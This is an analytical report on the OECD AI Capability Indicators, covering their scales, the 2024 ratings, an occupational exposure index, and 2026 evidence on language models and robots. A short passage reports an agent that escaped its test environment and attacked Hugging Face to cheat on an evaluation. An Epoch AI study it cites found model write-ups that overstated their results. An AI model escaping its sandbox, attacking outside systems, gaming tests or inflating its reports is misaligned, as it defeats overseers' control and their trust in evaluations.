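# How close AI systems are to human level on the OECD AI Capability Indicators

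## How the OECD built the scales and rated AI on them

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales that compare artificial intelligence (AI) with human abilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published them on 3 June 2025 as a beta version open to correction. Each scale covers one domain, such as language or vision, and has five levels. Level 1 is for problems AI solved long ago, and level 5 is for everything a human can do in that domain. A rating is the level the OECD's experts gave to the best AI of any kind in a domain, as of November 2024.

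The intended readers are policy makers, who have little use for raw benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a blog post on the launch, cites an OpenAI model that scored 0.893 on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, and asks whether that makes AI ready for use throughout the economy. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the method chapter of the 2025 report, also describes level 5 on all nine scales as a possible yardstick for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities, though definitions differ.

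By that standard, AI in late 2024 fell well short. The ratings below come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, another chapter of the same report.

| Domain | Rating, November 2024 | What AI at this level does | Systems the OECD gives as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Reliably understands and produces meaning, in several languages and in text, speech and images | GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT |
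| Creativity | 3 | Makes valuable and surprising things that depart from its training data | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalises from huge datasets to new situations, but does not learn in real time | Large language models |
| Vision | 3 | Copes with some variation in lighting and in the look of objects | The vision system of a high-end autonomous vehicle |
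| Social interaction | 2 | Recalls events, adapts slightly, detects emotion from tone and context | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Solves professional problems already stated in a field's own terms | Symbolic planners and model checkers |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitors its own understanding and makes informed guesses | The most advanced large language models |
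| Manipulation | 2 | Handles varied shapes in controlled settings with little clutter | Robot arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Carries out short, well-defined tasks in mostly static surroundings | Delivery robots; industrial automation |

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Metacognition means judging one's own knowledge and reasoning, and adjusting accordingly.

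The OECD based each domain's rating on the best-performing system of any type. The 3 for creativity comes from a program that plays board games, while the OECD put typical LLMs at 2. The 2 for problem solving comes from traditional symbolic software, which works by explicit rules and logic. The table therefore shows what the field could do if a different system were chosen for each domain, and overstates what any single system can do.

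### From test questions to scales

The OECD first took a more direct approach, asking whether AI could pass a test written for people. For a 2017 study, *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, Stuart Elliott, who now manages the indicators project, showed eleven computer scientists questions from the Survey of Adult Skills, the OECD's test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. They judged whether the technology of 2016 could answer each one. When the OECD repeated the literacy and numeracy parts in 2021, the experts thought AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions, up from about 55% in 2016, and roughly two thirds of the numeracy questions. They expected it to be able to answer every question on both tests by 2026.

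The percentages in these exercises are specialists' opinions about what an AI system could do, and nobody ran one on the test. They still point to a problem with the approach. If AI is likely to reach the top score on a test within ten years, the test will soon be unable to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. Tests for people also leave out much of what people find easy. The OECD makes this point about problem solving, where human expertise depends on tacit knowledge and on reading everyday situations that no one has written up as questions.

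The project, AI and the Future of Skills, spent the next years looking for something broader. In 2021 it published a volume on capabilities and assessments, in which psychologists and computer scientists reviewed the kinds of test that might be suitable. The OECD eventually decided that human tests are mainly useful as inspiration for new AI tests. It also decided against breaking jobs into tasks, as labour economists commonly do. The OECD notes that there are tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, and that most of them combine several abilities that AI may affect quite differently. A short list of abilities is easier to follow and has a human reference point that stays roughly fixed while the technology changes.

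### How a domain gets its level

The OECD worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists, and the process took about five years. For each domain, a few specialists identified the dimensions along which tasks get harder for AI. For language, these dimensions include the number of languages covered and the ability to reason. The specialists then described five levels that differ in kind rather than by small gains in score.

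The specialists then used benchmarks, competitions and analyses of individual systems to look for the highest level at which some AI system performs robustly and reliably. Good tests tend to exist for the middle levels but not for the higher ones, where the OECD relied on expert judgement, meaning ratings that specialists agree on. Twenty-five outside researchers reviewed the results in late 2024, some looking at the whole framework and others at a single scale in their own field.

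The OECD's figure of "over 50 experts" is accurate for the whole project but a little misleading for any one rating. Fourteen people signed the social interaction scale, two signed the problem-solving scale, and one researcher, Christian Lebiere, signed the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. Reviewers checked their work, but some scales started from the views of one or two people. The OECD expects many researchers to disagree with its judgements.

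It is also unclear how much of a level's description a system must meet to be rated at that level. In the overview chapter, the OECD requires "most aspects" of the capability described. In the method chapter, a rating means that AI can simulate "all aspects" up to that level, though any specific system may lack some. The difference affects the language rating. The experts placed LLMs right at the threshold between levels 2 and 3 and chose 3 because LLMs met most of the description. Under a strict reading of "all", LLMs would have stayed at 2. The two rules may be compatible if "all" applies to the field as a whole, so that one system supplies what another lacks. That reading would fit the OECD's remark that the scales reflect the general state of the art, but it would make a rating even less informative about any particular product.

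Some scales measure AI against an average person and others against an expert, which the OECD lists among the things to clarify. Level 5 for vision is ordinary human sight. On the creativity scale, AI that "mirrors the creativity of the general population" is at level 4, and level 5 requires work on a par with world-class creators, such as an internationally bestselling autobiography. An AI that equalled a typical person in every respect would therefore get a 5 for vision but a 4 for creativity, and would fail the OECD's suggested test for AGI.

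### Vision, where there was evidence to count

Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead, who wrote the vision scale, could examine hundreds of working systems. The scale runs from systems that do one task almost perfectly under tight constraints, as in much factory inspection, to systems that cope with every change of lighting, angle and scene a human might meet. Level 4 would suit a kitchen robot that has to recognise objects, work out where to grip them, track motion and check the result.

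The ratings covered 120 applications sampled from a database of more than 600, with preference given to those that performed their task fairly robustly. Half were rated at level 2, and substantial numbers were at levels 1 and 3. Three reached level 4, and none reached level 5.

As a cross-check, they broke vision down into 32 component abilities, such as detecting objects, locating them and analysing motion, and collected judgements on how well AI performs each. A third of the components were rated at level 2, many at 1 or 3, and a few at 4 or below 1. The judgements came from their own reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists, and answers from GPT-4o, so an AI system had a small part in grading AI.

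The two exercises agree fairly well, and the OECD concluded that level 3 was the highest at which robust systems existed. The evidence here is about as good as on any of the nine scales, but the rating is still debatable. Three applications are already at level 4, so it depends on how strictly one reads "robust". The level descriptions also overlap. Navigation for autonomous vehicles is a typical task at level 3, while autonomous vehicles interacting with dynamic traffic are an example at level 5, so a driverless taxi is hard to place on the scale.

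The rating of 3 for vision reflects what the better systems can do, but most applications in the sample were at level 2.

### Social interaction, where there was little

Few benchmarks capture the full complexity of social interaction, and people tend to see social responsiveness in machines that have none. So the OECD based its social interaction scale on a theory of what social life involves. Three of the scale's dimensions describe the setting: whether the participant has a body, remembers earlier encounters and has a distinct identity. The other four cover skills in communication, handling emotion, perceiving others and solving social problems. The OECD then rated some well-known systems on all seven.

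GPT-4o was rated level 2. The experts credited it with strong social memory but marked it down for having no body, no sense of identity and only limited social perception. Sony's robot pet, AIBO, was also rated level 2, though its strengths and weaknesses are nearly the opposite. It has a body and a basic identity but is worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems. The two ratings make sense only under the "most aspects" rule, because neither system fits the level 2 description completely. For example, the description includes combining simple movements to express emotion, which a chatbot cannot do.

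An AI without a body would lose marks on this scale because it can't gesture, even if it conversed as well as the most perceptive human. The argument for counting a body is that human social life as a whole happens between embodied people who meet repeatedly. But the OECD accepts that social interaction is possible without a body, and people do much of theirs by phone or in writing. GPT-4o's rating of 2 therefore doesn't show how well it talked with people in 2024.

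Level 5, the top of the scale, requires "unlimited, adaptive social memory" and the ability to solve even the most complex social problems instantly. No human has either, so level 5 appears to be set above the human equivalence it is supposed to mark.

The evidence is also somewhat inconsistent. The same short discussion that credits GPT-4o with strong social memory lists limited social memory, "leading to disjointed conversations", among the remaining challenges for AI. Both may be true of different systems or different kinds of memory, but without a test we can't tell. The vision rating could be wrong by a level because of a judgement about robustness, whereas the social rating depends on what is counted as social ability, and other reasonable choices would have produced a different rating.

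### Why every rating is a 2 or a 3

All nine ratings fall on two adjacent levels, which the OECD calls "an indirect consequence of our approach" to constructing the scales. The experts laid out the major steps in each field from the past to a hypothetical future of full human equivalence. They put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the steps still to come at the upper ones, so AI at the time was bound to land somewhere around the lower middle. A group using the same method in 2015 would probably also have given 2s and 3s to the much weaker systems of that year.

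The ratings therefore cannot be read as fractions of human level. The levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks steps without measuring the distance between them, so it is meaningless to conclude from the nine ratings' average of 2.4 out of 5 that AI is about halfway to human level. If the experts had divided the unsolved part of each field into eight levels instead of two or three, the same systems would have looked much further from the top. The scale also doesn't show how long each step will take, and moving from level 3 to level 4 might take one year or thirty.

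Levels are not comparable across domains either. On the knowledge scale, AI overcomes hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to present false information as fact, at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts a closely related skill, critically evaluating one's own knowledge, at level 3. The OECD attributes the difference to its experts' differing views of how hard the problem is, and says that future versions may need to harmonise the scales.

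The scales can show how AI changes over time. If a later panel rates language at level 4, a reader can see what has changed by looking up that level's description, which includes interpreting context appropriately and handling some languages with few written resources. But the OECD intends to revise the scales as well as the ratings, so a new rating could reflect either better AI or a revised scale.

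### Turning levels into gaps for 900 occupations

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, an OECD working paper of May 2026, uses the ratings to compare the level of AI in each domain with the level an occupation requires. It combines the differences into an "AI Capability Gap" index, on which a low value means that AI is already close to the level the job requires.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, a chapter of the 2025 report, uses O*NET, a United States database of about 900 occupations, to show how AI's ratings can be compared with the demands of a job. Its example is a teacher adapting lessons to the needs of different pupils. The OECD tentatively judged that this task requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI's November 2024 ratings were two levels too low in language and problem solving and three levels too low in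 social interaction.

Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest gap of any major group in the 2026 results, at 0.8. Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero. Production occupations follow at 2.0 and sales at 2.6. Legal occupations and educational instruction both have gaps of 5.8, and community and social services have the largest, at 6.4.

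AI can be far from human level on the OECD's scales and still have roughly the abilities that some jobs require, because few jobs call for level 5 on any scale. At the launch, the OECD wrote that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales", yet by its own later index, AI has roughly the abilities needed for a whole class of office jobs, such as billing clerk. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD does not offer the index as a forecast of automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and social choices.

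The index also runs into the problem, again, that the scales are ordinal. Subtracting one level from another assumes that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5, and combining the gaps across domains assumes that a level of vision is equivalent to some fixed number of levels of social interaction. Nothing in how the scales were built supports either assumption. A different calculation would probably still place clerks near one end and social workers near the other, but it might not preserve the difference between 5.8 and 6.4.

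Wealth Professional reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread well beyond clerical work, to jobs in computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to some in management and the life sciences. It therefore matters which year's AI the index describes, but the paper's abstract refers only to "current AI systems" and gives no year. The index probably uses the November 2024 ratings, the only ones the OECD is known to have published. If so, the ratings were already about eighteen months old when the paper appeared, and the one-level advance may describe present exposure better than the headline figures do.

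### The update that was due in early 2026

The OECD knew that its ratings would soon be out of date, and at the launch it promised to update the scales in early 2026. It postponed rating OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 until that update. Both are reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. It also postponed rating the agents of 2025, which are systems that use tools and take many steps on their own to finish a task.

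The OECD also planned two ways to address the shortage of evidence. It would recruit a standing panel of experts in 2025, modeled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, and question them every month from 2026 about abilities that no public benchmark tests. It would also hold a workshop in 2026 to identify the levels that most needed new tests, and begin work on those tests in 2027.

In a follow-up technical volume, the OECD documents the methods, responds to early feedback and includes a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, which it had left out of the beta release. The OECD scheduled a conference session, *AI’s Implications for work* (2026), for 1 April 2026 to introduce a database linking the indicators to occupations. The exposure measure followed in May.

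Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no new ratings. The OECD promoted the exposure measure on the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, in June 2026, but did not mention a new edition of the ratings, the monthly survey or the workshop there. The survey and the workshop may have gone ahead without publicity.

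## Language, reasoning and metacognition ratings against claims of near-parity

The missing update matters a great deal for the five scales on thinking and language, because AI companies say their systems have caught up with people in these areas or soon will. Some of the reasons the OECD's experts gave for their 2024 ratings have held up better than others.

### What held LLMs back in 2024

GPT-4o only just reached level 3 for language. The specialists looked at six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, the number of languages, the mix of text and speech, and the abilities to draw on knowledge, reason about it and learn. They sampled about half of the roughly forty types of language task that researchers test, such as translation and question answering. GPT-4o was strong on knowledge and languages. The OECD rated it no higher because it could not manage "well-formed analytical reasoning",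 hallucinated, and did not keep learning after its training. Apple's assistant Siri, which was weaker on knowledge and reasoning, reached level 2.

The level descriptions fit chatbots awkwardly. Essay scoring and text classification are the typical level 3 tasks, while dialogue, which is most of what ChatGPT does, is a typical level 4 task.

The level 2 rating for problem solving is based on symbolic software, which is superhuman at narrow jobs such as logistics planning. LLMs can take problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but the OECD called them brittle and put them nearer level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. The experts thought this still applied to the preview of o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in late 2024.

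The specialists had test results for metacognition, but the results were old. They used three benchmarks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for LLMs. The first tests whether a model can identify the information a question requires, the second whether it can tell if a given fact is knowable at all, and the third whether it can check claims against conflicting evidence. The specialists estimated how much metacognition each question required and compared that with how well LLMs did. The models they name are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was already twenty months old by November 2024.

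The OECD also gives two different ratings for these models. Its chapter on the scales places them at "levels 2-3", while its overview places the most advanced LLMs at level 2 and does not explain the difference. The ability to critically evaluate one's own knowledge separates level 3 from level 2, so the two ratings conflict on whether any LLMs had that ability in 2024.

The rating of 2 for LLMs on creativity is based more on theory than on testing. No comprehensive benchmark existed, and the OECD reasoned that systems trained on human writing would struggle to get far beyond it. It wrote that LLMs "seem unable to produce outputs that transform (i.e. advance) human thought". The evidence for the knowledge, learning and memory rating was also an analysis of how systems are designed.

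Hallucination counted against LLMs in both language and problem solving. The scales differ in how difficult they rate this problem, so a model that could reliably detect when it was guessing would overcome one obstacle to reaching the middle of the metacognition scale and the top of the knowledge and language scales.

### Claims that AI has already caught up

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described AI very differently in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, the same month as the OECD's ratings. He wrote that "we have recently built systems that are smarter than people in many ways". The OECD could accept that claim, since it considers symbolic planners superhuman at what they do and still rates them at level 2. Altman also made the stronger claim that ChatGPT is "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", but he supported it by citing the hundreds of millions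 of people who rely on ChatGPT, which is evidence of its reach rather than its abilities.

OpenAI's language has since become stronger. Altman told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the supposed point at which AI overtakes people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). On 3 September OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). A claim like that is hard to test against any scale, and Siegler treats it as marketing.

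Three days later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made the more specific claim that, by the company's own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Even in successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in more than half the time. OpenAI did not say that the system matched its researchers.

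Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has been less inclined to say that AI has reached human level. But in November 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "AI is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

The most careful case that human-level AI already exists is a comment published in *Nature* in early 2026. In it, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that current LLMs are AGI by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they define general intelligence as competence across many domains with real depth in each. They say it does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or a body, and on the last point they cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through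 text and synthesised speech.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, much as one might when assessing a person. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a March 2025 test, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because it is beyond nearly all humans. They argue that LLMs already meet the first two, so "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". In their view, hallucination doesn't change this conclusion, because people have false memories and biases and still count as intelligent.

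Critics dispute both the evidence and the terms. Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that benchmarks test particular capabilities under controlled conditions: "Benchmark success per se does not entail general intelligence." *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

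Much of the disagreement with the OECD comes from using different standards of human performance. Chen and colleagues ask whether an LLM does as well as an individual person, who is ignorant of most fields and often wrong. The OECD's level 5 is a much higher standard, so an AI could meet the first and fail the second without either side being wrong about what it can do.

### Forecasts that it soon will

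A forecast that AI will match people in two years implies that it doesn't yet. The forecasters therefore agree with the OECD about the present more than the headlines suggest. They also predict how fast AI will improve, which the OECD scales don't address.

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that "powerful AI" could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out". He defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do from a computer. He thought that if the trend continued, AI could be "better than humans at essentially everything" in only a few years. But his powerful AI has no body of its own, so it could arrive without any change in the OECD's robotics ratings. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing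 "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has shortened his estimate of the time until AGI several times. For a long time he said AGI was at least five to ten years away, according to 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026). 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he changed his estimate to three to five years in June 2026, and to two to three years in an interview with the Wall Street Journal in October.

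Hassabis has also kept a demanding definition of AGI, which must have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including original thought. He regards high scores on popular benchmarks as narrow optimisation. In February 2026 he proposed an "Einstein test", which 程 describes, to see whether an AI given only the science known before 1901 can derive Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity. The test is closer to level 5 on the OECD's creativity scale than to anything Chen and colleagues would require.

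OpenAI's target is narrower. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki expected that by March 2028 AI might do "a significant fraction of our research" alongside the company's staff.

People outside the companies disagree more. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it had advanced in mathematics. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel and Erdil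 are forecasting somewhat different things.

### The 2026 proofs and the upper levels

The readings below are not the OECD's own. They apply its published level descriptions to later evidence, and its experts might apply them differently.

The statement about advancing human thought has aged worst. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved using AI. The same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic steps, and that no method can do better. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be 2. The result was therefore both new and surprising, and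 surprise is the quality the OECD thought LLMs struggled to produce.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify. Altman had forecast in June 2025 that 2026 would likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights", and on this evidence he was right.

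These proofs would do little to raise AI's rating on the problem-solving scale, because its levels depend mostly on how messy a problem is when the AI receives it. Levels 1 and 2 are for problems already stated in a field's own terms, level 3 is for problems described in everyday words, and level 4 is for problems that the AI must first notice in a complex social setting. Open questions in mathematics, such as the exponent of matrix multiplication, are already stated precisely, so an AI could settle all of them and, on that evidence alone, stay at level 2.

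That makes the scale a poor guide to intellectual difficulty, but it is designed this way because some problems have to be found before they can be solved. One of the OECD's examples at level 5 is a teacher detecting that one pupil is bullying another. Theorem proving gives no evidence about that skill, but it does remove much of the case for leaving LLMs at level 1. Since they also accept problems in plain language, level 3 now looks like a reasonable minimum. The proofs also weaken the criticism of analytical reasoning that kept GPT-4o's rating down on the language scale, where a current model might well reach level 4.

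On the creativity scale, the proofs meet only half of the level 5 description. The work must be on a par with that of world-class creators, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely is. But the AI must also decide what to make and when, "driven by its intrinsic goals", and as far as is known, people chose these problems.

The same distinction came up after an incident in July 2026, when an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and had not formed their own goals. OpenAI doesn't seem to want an AI that meets this part of level 5 by forming its own goals. Altman and Pachocki write that "a key long-term role for people will be deciding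 what is worth doing". If other developers agree, AI may stay below level 5 for creativity because nobody wants to build AI that sets its own goals.

The examples lower down the scale are also out of order. Writing a wedding speech, which chatbots have done for years, is a level 4 task, above winning a political debate at level 3.

### Self-assessment and research judgement

The metacognition scale's examples have the same problem. At level 5, an assistant must find a file whose name refers to "an eclipse or similar" and email it to someone called Jason. It has to decide whether a match is close enough, whether to give up, and whether it can use the email system. This is routine for agents in 2026, and much easier than many of the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. It even looks easier than the level 2 example, which is to do a customer's weekly shopping within a budget, replace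 unavailable products sensibly and ask only when in doubt.

The general description of level 5 is much more demanding. The system must trade off goals and resources over long tasks, decide when to delegate or abandon a task, and assess its own abilities accurately. Two studies by the research group Epoch AI give reason to doubt that current models can assess their own abilities accurately.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.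 In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, a nearly textbook failure of metacognition.

The other study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, came out on 7 October. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent one.

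Neither study shows that AI is below the level of an ordinary person. Most people could not do Epoch AI's research or improve on a recent training method, and Chen and colleagues would say that no one doubts those people's general intelligence as a result. The results bear more directly on claims that AI matches experts. They also contrast with the proofs AI systems produced in the same autumn. One likely explanation is that a proof can be checked step by step, so a system can try many ideas and keep the one that works. There is no such check for deciding which of many findings matters, so the system has to rely on its own judgement.

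AI agents can arguably now complete tasks like the examples at the upper levels of the metacognition scale, but still fail at the self-assessment that the scale's descriptions call for. They would be rated level 4 based on the examples, but level 3 based on the descriptions.

### Learning after training

The third fault in GPT-4o was that it could not learn after training. This is less of a barrier to level 4 on the language scale than it sounds, because the OECD describes learning that allows "major version releases without significant architectural changes", and developers do that to a model. The knowledge scale is stricter, since a level 4 system learns step by step by interacting with the world and other agents, and looks for gaps in its knowledge.

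An agent can save notes and reread them later, which gives it a kind of memory, but the underlying model doesn't change. Amodei's account of faster progress also relies on one generation of models helping to build the next, so most of the learning he describes still happens in training. Chen and colleagues, in Johnson's summary, object that industry leaders demand "instant learning", which is more than anyone asks of a person. That objection is partly fair, but people do expect a new colleague to learn enough on the job to be better at it after six months.

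Judged by the wording of the level descriptions, LLMs probably remain at level 3 for knowledge, learning and memory, as in 2024. The typical tasks at level 5 include "performing scientific research", and AI already does some of that without having met the requirements of level 4.

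## Manipulation and robotic intelligence ratings against the claims of robot makers

The 2026 proofs have no bearing on the OECD's manipulation and robotic intelligence scales, because the AI systems that produced them have no bodies. The OECD rated AI at level 2 on both scales. Robot makers have since shown machines doing a chore that the OECD lists at level 4.

### Handling objects and carrying out whole tasks

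Elena Messina's manipulation scale rates how well robots handle objects. It bases a task's difficulty on the action (such as grasping or fastening), the object, the surroundings, and constraints such as time. A robot's level also depends on how much variation in these it can cope with.

Robotic intelligence means carrying out whole tasks independently. Cherie Ho and three colleagues judged it on six dimensions: the complexity of the task, how abstractly it is defined, how much social interaction it involves, the ethical issues it raises, the complexity of the surroundings, and the degree of uncertainty. The OECD gives typical tasks for each level.

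| Level | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving cereal boxes from fixed positions into cases | Vacuuming floors; basic factory assembly |
| 2 | Putting toy blocks from a table into a container | Moving materials around a factory; picking fruit |
| 3 | Setting a table for a meal | Both transport and cleaning in a hospital; helping to assemble furniture |
| 4 | Unloading a dishwasher | Cooking with whatever ingredients are available |
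| 5 | Helping a person dress; search and rescue | Home assistance for people with disabilities; high-performance driving in diverse, dynamic environments |

Messina found 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation, but none fully covered level 4 or 5. Factory robot arms do well at fixed jobs but struggle with fragile or irregular objects in less orderly places.

Robotic intelligence had few benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues combined a literature review with workshops and interviews to establish what researchers agreed on. They kept delivery robots and industrial automation at level 2 because robots could not reliably perform multi-step tasks or work with people. That rating reflects what researchers believed in 2024 more than any measurement.

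### Demonstrations, production targets and paid work

Figure, a Californian company, aims "to ship humanoid robots with human level intelligence", according to Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding*. On 27 January 2026, Figure released a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. Ngo (2026) reports in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* that the sequence took four minutes and 61 separate actions. Figure called it the most complex task a humanoid had yet completed autonomously.

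Demonstrations like this have come faster than some roboticists expected. Benjie Holson set a series of household challenges for humanoid robots and thought the hardest might take a year or more. He told Scientific American that robots did almost all of them within three months, and he has since published a harder set.

Targets for building or deploying humanoid robots are not evidence of what the robots can do, and Tesla's latest claims are mostly about volume. On 21 October 2026 it announced that it had started making its Optimus humanoid on production lines in Fremont, California, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, though he warned of a slow start and setbacks. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000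 humanoid robots* (2026) reports a more modest plan, in which the logistics company GXO may take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's robots over four years if trials succeed.

HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. The Chinese maker AgiBot led with 28.8% of them, and UBTECH, also Chinese, moved up to third place. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where a robot may need to walk and attract attention more than handle things.

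Figure's work for BMW is better evidence, because the robots had a production job. According to Sacra's investor profile *Figure AI*, the Figure 02 model worked ten-hour shifts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, over 11 months. It loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour, and Figure has since deployed 40 newer robots there. But the parts count does not show how often a robot failed or needed help, and loading parts in a factory is level 2 work. The OECD still expected robots at this level to affect jobs wherever a business can standardise objects and surroundings.

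### How often robots finish a household task

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is the best independent measure of multi-step work, although its robots and houses are simulated. The 2026 challenge had 100 household tasks in seven houses, ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The organisers gave each team 200 demonstrations of every task, in which people operated the simulated robot remotely.

The winning system in the BEHAVIOR Challenge fully completed 48.2% of its trials and the runner-up 41.2%, according to the runner-up team's paper, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Each system had 20 private trials on each of 100 tasks. The previous year's winner managed 12.4%, with ten private trials on each of 50 tasks, according to the challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

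Easier tasks don't explain the improvement, because He and colleagues' system also completed 38.1% of trials on the 50 tasks from 2025. The time limit was tighter in 2026 too, at 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration instead of twice. The demonstrations took about six minutes on average, but the people in them were steering a robot. They would presumably have been much quicker using their own hands, so a robot can meet the limit and still be slow by human standards.

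The systems are much better at doing a task once than at doing it reliably. In tests by He and colleagues, success reached 79.5% when they counted the best result from any version of their system on each test set-up, but a single fixed version succeeded about half as often. The OECD requires consistent performance, so only the lower figure counts towards a rating.

Self-reported results can also look better than official ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports 45.4% success on the public BEHAVIOR tests. The official figure for a system of the same name on the private tests was 32.0%. The team may have improved its system after submitting it, but He and colleagues got nearly the same result on the public and private tests.

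LLMs can now control these simulated robots too. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 14 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit, the agent averaged 0.639, against 0.108 for the model they had trained on demonstrations. They had picked tasks on which the agent had already done better, so the comparison is biased in its favour. In a broader test that He and colleagues describe, another team tried GPT-6 Astra once on each of the 100 tasks and reported 37% success. Preparing for and carrying out each task took more than 400 minutes on average, which is too slow for a household robot.

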